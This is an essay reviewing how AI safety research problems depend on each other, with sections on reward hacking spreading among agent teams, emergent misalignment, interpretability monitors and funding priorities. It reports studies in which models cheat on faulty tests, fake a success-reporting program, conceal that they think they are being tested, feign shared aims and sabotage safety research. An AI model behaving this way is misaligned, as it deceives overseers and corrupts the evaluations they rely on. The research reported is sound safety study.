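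If it is necessary, a team that began with everything under one person and one system would get stuck at corrigibility, because it would need results from a direction listed under one person and several systems. The diagram has no arrow showing this. If it is merely helpful, the team could continue and use the results when they arrived.

There is some reason to expect that self-indication uncertainty is helpful for corrigibility but not necessary. One alternative is to make a system uncertain about its own reward, so that it treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that shutting down would serve its goal. Critch and Krueger report that this can fail if designers specify the uncertainty badly, and that too much uncertainty makes the system perform poorly. Someone who solved both problems might achieve corrigibility without self-indication uncertainty.

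### Two directions that conflict

All the links so far are positive, but directions can also conflict. Direction 21 aims to let a committee discuss an AI system without the system learning what its members say. Direction 22 aims for the system to model how the committee deliberates, so it can fill in details the committee left out. Critch and Krueger call direction 22 "directly contrary" to direction 21, and a reader's account, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, describes the two as "diametrically opposed".

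Suppose a committee of five people oversees a system that runs an electricity grid. They tell it to keep prices fair during a cold winter but don't define "fair". With a good model of the committee, the system could work out what they would have decided in a longer meeting. The same model might also predict that two members are close to proposing a shutdown. The system would then have inferred something the members wanted to keep private, without anyone leaking it.

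Critch and Krueger suggest a partial defence borrowed from research on fairness. Researchers have developed ways to stop a system from basing decisions on certain facts, such as a person's race, even when it has access to them. A similar constraint might make the system ignore private deliberations it happened to observe. But direction 22 requires the system to act on its model of the deliberations, so designers would have to separate the parts it may use from those it must ignore. Critch and Krueger call finding a way to serve both aims an "interesting and potentially important meta-problem".

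Neither a category list nor the lattice shows the conflict. A list could put both directions under a heading such as "working with committees", which would suggest that they belong together. The lattice is more misleading. Direction 21 is the only one under multi/single comprehension, and an arrow runs from there to the cell that contains direction 22, so someone who relied on the diagram would expect progress on privacy to help with modelling the committee.

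That arrow may still be correct for another direction in the same cell. People who disagree about a plan may be willing to tell the system things that they would hide from one another. Critch and Krueger suggest adapting differential privacy, a set of mathematical methods for using a group's data without revealing much about any one member, both to this problem and to the privacy of individual committee members. The arrow therefore covers one plausible case of help and one of conflict. Adding a plus or minus sign would not fix this, because the correct sign depends on which two directions the arrow is taken to connect.

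One research direction can even both help and harm another. Formal verification may need cognitive models to state what safety means. But if researchers publish detailed models of people, developers could tune their systems to pass safety tests that use those models without making the systems safe more generally. The research helps with verification while an independent tester keeps the models private, but harms it once they are public.

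Critch and Krueger write that such conflicts at best suggest a "hedged portfolio" of approaches, and at worst may force researchers to cut some approaches short. A funder would need to know which pairs conflict, and that information is only in the text.

### The bulk of the effects

Critch and Krueger have a good reply to much of this. They say only that the lattice "summarizes the bulk" of the effects readers should expect between directions, which allows for exceptions. Most arrows follow the lattice in both counts, 21 of 34 (62%) in the narrow one and 32 of 55 (58%) in the wide one, and far more run forward than backward.

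The agreement is also better than chance. Of the 812 possible arrows between directions, 248 would follow the lattice and another 248 would run backward. If someone drew 34 of them at random, the result would on average look like this:

| | Follow the lattice | Stay in one cell | No order | Run backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrows | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Arrows in the text | 21 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

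(The random figures add up to 33 because of rounding.)

Most of this agreement comes from the two ends of the lattice. Twelve arrows lead out of the first cell, single/single comprehension, and only two lead into it. Seven lead into the last cell, multi/multi control, and none lead out. The text therefore supports placing research on understanding one system early and research on controlling many systems for many people late.

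The middle of the lattice fits less well than the ends. Fifteen of the 34 arrows touch neither end. Of these, four follow the lattice, four stay within one cell, six join cells that the lattice does not order, and one runs backward. All four that follow the lattice start from belief inference or cognitive models, the two directions that arguably belong in the first cell. Moving them there removes two of the diagram's backward arrows but leaves the narrow count with no arrows that support the middle. The wide count adds a little support, with five more arrows that follow the lattice and touch neither end, such as one from interpretable reporting to hierarchical learning.

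Neither count supports the diagram's three arrows from multi/single to multi/multi delegation, one for each human ability. Critch and Krueger do not list any multi/single direction under either heading as helping a multi/multi one. This may only reflect how they wrote the report. None of the nine directions that involve several people has an "Instrumental motivation" entry, so the omission is only weak evidence that the links don't exist. Still, a reader who doubts these arrows has no worked example to examine.

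The comparison cannot show whether any of the dependencies are real. Critch and Krueger both drew the diagram and wrote the text, and they placed directions with the lattice in mind, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that they were consistent. The backward arrows are equally weak evidence that the drawn order is wrong, because they rest on sentences about what "could" or "may" help, and Critch and Krueger might withdraw some of those sentences if asked.

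The mismatch does make the diagram a poor guide to individual directions. In the wide count, cognitive models help with eight other directions, more than any other direction does. Five of those eight are in the same cell as cognitive models or an earlier one. A funder who followed the diagram strictly would fund all five comprehension directions before any work on cognitive models, so three of the comprehension directions would go without the help of that work.

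Few readers are likely to notice whether the diagram matches the text, because people who summarise the report tend to leave out the links between directions. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* describes all 29 directions and explains what "Instrumental motivation" means, but omits nearly all of the links under that heading. A newsletter summary skipped the directions altogether. Its writer explains in a forum post that shares the report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that including them would have made the summary too long, and that the introduction and categorisation seemed "more important on average".

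## What experiments show about dependence between safety problems

Critch and Krueger based their arrows on argument, as did Hendrycks and colleagues. A researcher can test an arrow from A to B by changing A, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether B changes.

### The standard of evidence

To test whether a more accurate reward model helps prevent reward hacking, a team could train two reward models, one on ten times as much data as the other, and then train identical agents against each. If the agent with the better reward model hacks its reward less often, the result supports an arrow between the two problems in the prerequisite graph. But if that agent also started from a better model, the team couldn't tell which change mattered. If both agents hack their rewards equally often, either the arrow doesn't exist or ten times the data was too small a change to reveal it.

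A requiring arrow needs much more evidence than a helping arrow, because it means that B can't be solved by any route that leaves out A. Researchers can't try every route, so repeated failures without A only make the requirement more plausible. Since a single success without A refutes it, experiments are much better at turning requiring arrows into helping arrows than at proving that a requirement holds.

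The arrows in an agenda link research problems, while experiments usually measure how two properties of a system are related, such as cheating on tests and lying to operators. If cheating leads to lying, research on preventing cheating should also reduce lying, but only if it removes the cheating. A company that penalises the cheating it can see might end up with a model that cheats where it isn't monitored.

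### From one agent to many

Critch and Krueger expect research on one AI system to help with groups of systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how well a single agent's good behaviour holds up once the agent can see what others have done. The study included 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the test's wrong answer.

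Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison has a weakness, because nobody chose which agents would see a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its teammates cheat more. In later experiments, Vaid removed this weakness by planting the same cheat in the file and changing one thing at a time.

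| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The agent no longer reads that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 96% | 81% |
| The cheat appears as the agent's own earlier attempt, not a teammate's | 100% | 86% |
| An honest teammate posts a warning in the team chat (cheat not marked as accepted) | 64% | 21% |

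These results are good evidence that the contents of the file changed the agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that the cause was social, since 86% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was supposedly their own. Belonging to a team also had little effect by itself. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, but Vaid traced this to the sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated 44% of the time. In teams of 256 with an empty file, only 2 of 159 agents cheated.

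Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or may simply learn a working method from the file. Both probably contribute. An AI reviewer that checked the submissions approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on one problem grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

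For the arrow from one system to many, Vaid measured whether a lone agent's good score carries over to a group, keeping the model the same and changing its surroundings. The good score often didn't carry over. With no accepted cheat in the file, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. After one accepted cheat, the rates were 86% and 58%, so gpt-4.1 went from looking safer than gpt-5.6-terra to cheating more often.

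To test the arrow directly, researchers would train one copy of a model to resist cheating when alone, leave another copy unchanged, and put both into teams. The closest the study comes is comparing different companies' models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Something in how a single model is trained can apparently protect a group, but Claude differs from the OpenAI models in too many ways to identify the cause. Vaid also cites other researchers' finding that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

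The methods carried over better than the scores did. In the experiments with a planted file, the "teammates" existed only as entries in that file, so a problem that arises in groups could be studied with one live agent. This is a modest example of the flow-through that Critch and Krueger expect.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents outside the laboratory also choose what they read. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent spread may have been cheaters finding one another.

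ARCHES would have prepared a reader for Vaid's results better than either list. DeepMind's three areas and the four problems of 2021 have no heading for groups of AI systems, so a reader would probably have classed the faulty test as a specification or proxy gaming problem and tested one model at a time. The ARCHES diagram separates one system from several. However, a reader who missed the text's warning about early release could take the arrow between them to mean that a well-behaved agent will stay well behaved among other agents.

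### Optimising a flawed measure

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that learned measures of what people want must become more robust to the systems that optimise them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much this robustness helps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The large model's verdicts on pairs of answers were used to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The paper then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the large model's score, called the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score from the small reward model kept rising.

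One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method the gold score follows a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Halving β with α unchanged therefore doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

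In a hypothetical case where α = 1 and β = 1/3, the gold score peaks at 0.75 when d = 1.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 25 answers. If a better reward model lowers β to 1/6, the peak rises to 1.5 at d = 3, which corresponds to picking the best of about 22,000.

Gao and colleagues' design is close to an ideal test of an arrow, because they varied only the size of the reward model and fixed the size of the language model and the amount of data. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. In other runs, they varied the amount of data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and above that more data gave better gold scores. They proposed the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000.

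The main limitation is that the gold score came from another model, not from people. A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), has the same limitation because it used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. Its formula, which includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in its results.

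The curves seem to show that a better reward model helps but isn't required, although Hendrycks and colleagues worded this dependency as a requirement. A better reward model postpones the peak, but a team with a poor one can still make some progress if it stops training early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the language model for straying from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. Knowing when to stop is difficult because a team training on human feedback has no gold score to watch.

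Direct alignment algorithms offer another possible way around the problem, because they train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation there as well, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described it accurately. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. The failure of an alternative is the kind of evidence needed to establish a prerequisite, although this result rules out only one of many possible alternatives.

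The 2021 paper's section on proxy gaming gives reason to expect these results, but its headings list robustness and alignment side by side without showing a connection. The ARCHES diagram also gives little indication of one, because its cells are too broad to show a link between the accuracy of a reward model and the behaviour of the agent that learns from it.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

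Anthropic researchers reported a more surprising dependency in late 2025. They taught models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them in coding environments from the company's own production training, where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misbehaviour that results from training on one narrow fault.

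*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that the effect in Anthropic's study was strong and consistent, and that three countermeasures worked. Two were preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied. The third, *inoculation prompting*, tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the wider misbehaviour doesn't follow.

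Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on two versions of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, one that a model could exploit and one with every loophole patched, and ran the training five times on each version. One of their evaluations casts the model as an assistant at a trading firm. The model learns that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation.

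Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these evaluations, and models trained on the patched version did not. Models that cheated after reading an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Preventing cheating is therefore one way to avoid the wider misbehaviour, but not the only way, so this is a helping arrow.

The link between reward hacking and misalignment seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating. Jose and Stastny tried to change that interpretation in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. By the usual measures this worked. The model described reward hacking favorably, defended that view in debate and rated its own hacks less harshly. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never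 seen the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

That result matters for anyone testing an arrow, because a researcher who checked only what the model said about reward hacking would have wrongly concluded that A had changed, and would then have misread B's failure to improve.

Other teams found weaker links or none. At UK AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They easily got models to cheat but had more difficulty producing wider misalignment. In their most striking run with synthetic documents alone, a small Olmo model framed a colleague 65% of the time, but its average across all the evaluations was 12.8%. Models given the same training with the cheats disabled also became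 slightly more misaligned. Training on documents about reward hacking made two of the four models more misaligned before they had any chance to cheat, so the documents may account for part of the effect.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b without the documents, on a wide variety of exploitable coding environments, and let the models find the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and at one point replaced a system program with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations, except for one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. Telling the models during training that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable made no difference, although it ought to strengthen any association between cheating and being bad.

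Both models became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on insecure code, so neither is immune. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character, but they say their training may have been too short or too focused on software engineering. Taylor, Chua and colleagues found something in between in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*. Models they trained on examples of harmless cheating went on to cheat in new ways, such as hacking a chess game, but only some became more broadly misaligned.

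| Study | How the models learned to cheat | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Production coding environments, with prior knowledge of the cheats | Strong and consistent |
| Taylor and colleagues | Examples of harmless cheating | In some cases |
| Golechha and colleagues | Open coding environments, with hints or documents | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Varied coding environments, with no hints | Almost none |
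| Jose and Stastny | Coding problems with incorrect tests, with hints | Clear, unless a prompt excused the cheating |

The published record may still make the link look more dependable than it is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed and were never published. The effect of inoculation is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny note that the UK AISI team saw no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

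Preventing wider misalignment therefore depends on preventing cheating for some models under some training, but not for others. No agenda examined here has a notation for a dependence that varies this way, and neither the lists nor the graphs would have led a reader to expect it. The lists put reward hacking under specification or alignment, beside problems it might affect, and ARCHES has no direction devoted to it. Mallah's 2017 map comes closest, with its chain from reward hacking through goal stability to corrigibility. Someone who followed it would at least have checked whether a model that cheats also resists oversight. But Mallah's word "prerequisite" was too strong if a sentence in a prompt can break the link while the cheating continues.

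### Full and partial transparency

Transparency is in the first cell of the ARCHES lattice. For years, many researchers hoped to understand almost completely how a model works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan for AI and hoped to reach it before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

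Part of the reason is urgency. People who supervise AI systems rely heavily on reading the models' written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The other part is that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools.

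*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translators. The translator has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a pattern of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a short description in words. The second is trained to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

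Anthropic used the translator to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the translator did better than those without it. This comparison directly tests a helping arrow by giving some auditors more transparency into the model, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the audit improves.

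Cruder tools also help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons, the smallest working units of a network, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had altered. Vaid similarly trained a simple detector on a small open model to recognise when the model had permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the model scored 0.49 after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, although the margins of error overlap.

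Whether full understanding is a requirement or only a help depends on the goal. It is not required for catching some misbehaviour in today's models, because people already do that without it. It may or may not be required for being confident that a very capable model is not deceiving anyone, because nobody has yet achieved that by any method.

Lindsey's team does not consider the new monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that misses one harmful action in ten would let 2 through if other safeguards left it only 20 to catch, but 100 if it were the main safeguard and faced 1,000. Such a tool can be very useful as an extra layer but fall far short of replacing whatever full understanding was meant to provide. UK AISI adds in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones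 could get worse as AI develops.

The change of priorities is also a different kind of evidence from an experiment. A laboratory may set a problem aside because solving it turned out to be unnecessary, or because it is necessary but too hard to solve in time, and Anthropic's decision is consistent with either reason. Nobody can run the direct test, because it would require a fully understood model to compare with the others.

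Each format matches only part of these findings. The arrows in ARCHES lead from comprehension to everything else, and the audits support this. But a reader who took those arrows as requirements would have waited for comprehension to be finished before building monitors. DeepMind's 2018 list puts interpretability and monitoring together under assurance, in no particular order, which is closer to how the work went. Neither format suggests that failures of control could also guide research on comprehension. Lindsey writes that investigations of real incidents, in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, now shape what the team studies.

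## Setting priorities from a list and from a graph

Anthropic's interpretability team was choosing among its own projects, while a funder has to choose among the projects of many teams. A common method is to score each topic separately and start with the highest-scoring one. Critch and Krueger declined to rank their 29 directions, but other researchers have tried to score topics across the field.

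### A survey of 105 topics

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas, grouped in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers to rate them, and 53 rated at least one. Respondents chose the categories they knew and gave their agreement with two statements about each sub-area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

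- *Importance*: resolving the sub-area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: spending about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on the sub-area's challenges.

A sub-area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the highest possible score is 25. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 sub-areas with fewer than three ratings on either statement. These are some of the 76 that remained:

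| Rank | Promise | Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Raters (importance / tractability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.25 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 / 4 |
| 2 | 20.22 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 | 20.19 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 / 4 |
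| 4 | 19.70 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 / 9 |
| 5 | 19.13 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 / 4 |
| 13 | 17.50 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 / 7 |
| 55 | 11.57 | Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 8 / 7 |
| 76 | 4.67 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 / 3 |

The top-ranked sub-area, research on forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow, got its perfect importance score from three people. If a fourth had answered "neutral", its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and it would have tied for fourth place. Eight of the top 15 sub-areas had four or fewer importance ratings. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as "directional".

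Their list of the 15 most promising sub-areas also breaks their own rule, which was to include only sub-areas averaging at least 4 on both statements. The 11th and 12th have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. The sub-areas ranked 16th and 19th meet the rule and should have taken their places.

The 29 sub-areas without a score include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Too few people rated them, which is different from rating them poorly, but a funder who reads only the ranking will see neither the unscored sub-areas nor the low-scoring ones.

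### Value to other research

O'Brien and colleagues didn't tell respondents whether to count a sub-area's value to other research. The tractability statement refers only to progress on the sub-area's own challenges, but the importance statement can be read either way. One expert might rate interpretability foundations highly because a better theory of how models represent concepts would lead to better monitors. Another might rate them low because the theory alone wouldn't prevent any deaths. Respondents disagreed about this sub-area more than about most others, though the ratings don't show whether they disagreed because they read the statement differently.

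The lowest scores went to theoretical work, such as the study of how training algorithms find good solutions. The scores don't show whether such work is of little use for safety or is useful mainly through other research that respondents didn't consider.

Low tractability is ambiguous too. Access control and interface hardening, which protects a model from theft, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such sub-areas need larger programmes lasting several years. That is good advice if the obstacle is money, but a larger budget may not help yet if the sub-area depends on a result from another one. Respondents could describe "key obstacles" in a free-text answer, but these answers did not affect the score.

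Asking experts about every possible arrow between 105 sub-areas would take nearly 11,000 questions. A shorter survey would have each expert give two importance ratings, one for direct benefits only, and name the three sub-areas that would gain most from progress in their own.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A scores 2 for importance and 4 for tractability, so its promise is 2 × 4 = 8. Project B scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, so its promise is 5 × 2 = 10. A funder with only these scores chooses B.

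Now suppose there may be an arrow from A to B. If the arrow is real, solving A would raise B's tractability from 2 to 4 and B's score from 10 to 20, which adds 10 points to A's score. If the arrow has a probability *p* of being real, A's expected score is 8 + 10*p*, which is higher than B's 10 whenever *p* is above 0.2.

The threshold is low because one possible mistake is much more expensive than the other:

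| | The arrow is real | The arrow is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 18 | 8 |
| Fund B | 10 | 10 |

The funder loses 8 points by ignoring a real arrow and 2 by trusting a false one. This result depends on how much solving A would help with B. If it raised B's tractability only to 2.5, the gain would be 2.5 points, and *p* would have to exceed 0.8 to justify trusting the arrow.

The extra points also depend on the project on A succeeding and somebody then working on B. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, the threshold doubles to 0.4. A funder who can pay for both projects, one after the other, has an easier decision. Doing B first yields 18 points, while doing A first yields 18 if the arrow is false and 28 if it is real. Unless delaying B would do serious harm, A should go first even if the arrow is unlikely to be real.

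Double counting can reverse the answer. Suppose A's direct importance is only 1, but the experts rated it 2 because they knew it might help with B. A's direct score should then be 4, not the published 8, and its total value is 4 + 10*p*. A funder who gives the arrow a 40% chance but starts from the published score will calculate 8 + 4 = 12 and choose A. The correct total is 4 + 4 = 8, so B is the better choice.

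The funder can also count the same gain twice. If either A or a third project could raise B's tractability to 4, adding 10 points to each of their scores would count 20 points of benefit, although B's score can rise by only 10.

Speculative arrows are another problem, because a researcher who wants a grant can nearly always think of something the work might help. Ten arrows worth 10 points each add 10 points to a project if each has a 10% chance of being real, but only 2 points if the chance is 2%. Few people can tell a 10% chance from a 2% chance, especially when experiments on a single link disagree as much as those on reward hacking do.

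Finally, the point scale is arbitrary. "Agree" (4) isn't twice as much agreement as "disagree" (2). If the survey had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, A would score 1 × 3 = 3 and B would score 4 × 1 = 4. The arrow would be worth 8 points, and the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.125. The calculation helps identify which assumptions affect a decision, but a close decision shouldn't depend on the exact threshold.

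### Critch's ratings after ARCHES

In November 2020, six months after publishing ARCHES, Critch rated ten existing research areas one by one in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored each area on how helpful contributions to it would be in preventing disasters on the scale of human extinction, how much people concerned about such disasters would learn from it, and how neglected it was. He calls the scores "entirely subjective".

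| Area | Simplest setting (people/systems) | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
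| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |

(All scores are out of 10.)

Many of the helpfulness scores depend on a political argument. Critch thinks governments will find it hard to demand something of AI companies if nobody knows how to do it. A company can call a demand unrealistic if a suitable method is ten years away, but it will find that harder if the method is one year away or already exists. He therefore favours research that would show future rules are feasible. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, scores 7 partly because he expects society to need rules for large numbers of AI systems that act too fast for people to monitor. The arrows in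 ARCHES connect research areas to each other, so they don't show this kind of benefit to lawmaking.

Robustness and preference learning score 1 because companies already have commercial reasons to pursue them, and because Critch expects progress to bring forward the release of powerful systems. He still calls work on one person and one system "a good first step" towards understanding many of each. An area that helps later research can therefore still score low because ARCHES warns that early release does harm. In the worked example, if solving A also did 3 points of harm by speeding up releases, A would be worth 5 + 10*p* and the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

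Rating educational value separately can give credit for indirect benefits. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, scores only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, because Critch thinks it does the most to expose faulty assumptions about safety. Accountability ties for first on helpfulness but comes last on educational value, since there is little technical work to learn from. Students and established researchers may therefore have reason to choose different areas.

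The explanations also contain links that the scores omit, and a reader who sorted the table by score would miss them. Critch recommends applying agent foundations to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability, but is wary of using it to make AI more capable in general. He writes that accountability depends on transparency and explainability. He also suggests an order for work on side effects, starting with accidents, then harm one party does to outsiders, and finally harm several parties do together.

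In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questions the score for robustness. Critch assumes that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better methods lead to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Christiano suggests that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so a company with better methods might release a somewhat slower but more reliable system. Critch replies that reliability matters so much that he can treat it as the only factor.

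Christiano and Critch also disagree about how far solutions for one person and one system would carry over to society. Christiano expects organisations to use aligned systems much as individuals would, and expects systems representing different people to interact through markets and democracies. Critch thinks that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant could make society less stable, and that systems need to be transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

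So they disagree partly about how strong the path in ARCHES is from single/single to multi/multi delegation. Readers who have only the scores can argue about whether preference learning deserves a 1 or a 5, but a graph that shows the path also lets them ask what would have to happen for a well-aligned assistant to make a group safer, and perhaps test part of the answer.

### Problems that need no ranking

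A funder doesn't have to rank problems if it can afford to fund work on all of them at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to work on ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and refined them using scores from three to five benchmarks.

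The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untreated models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The main experiments treated each failure separately, so the agents made progress on each one without first fixing the other nine. This is evidence against strict requirements among the ten. Progress on one failure may still help with another, and fully solving one may still require progress on another.

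In this case, a category list is a good plan. The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours costs up to $960 per problem, plus computing. Working on all ten problems would cost up to $9,600 in fees. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so one researcher using the full eight hours allowed for an idea would cost $1,200.

The 28 human researchers in the study contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could improve their methods after seeing results and the humans could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

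The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. But people still chose the benchmarks, and this choice mattered because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data to imitate the benchmark.

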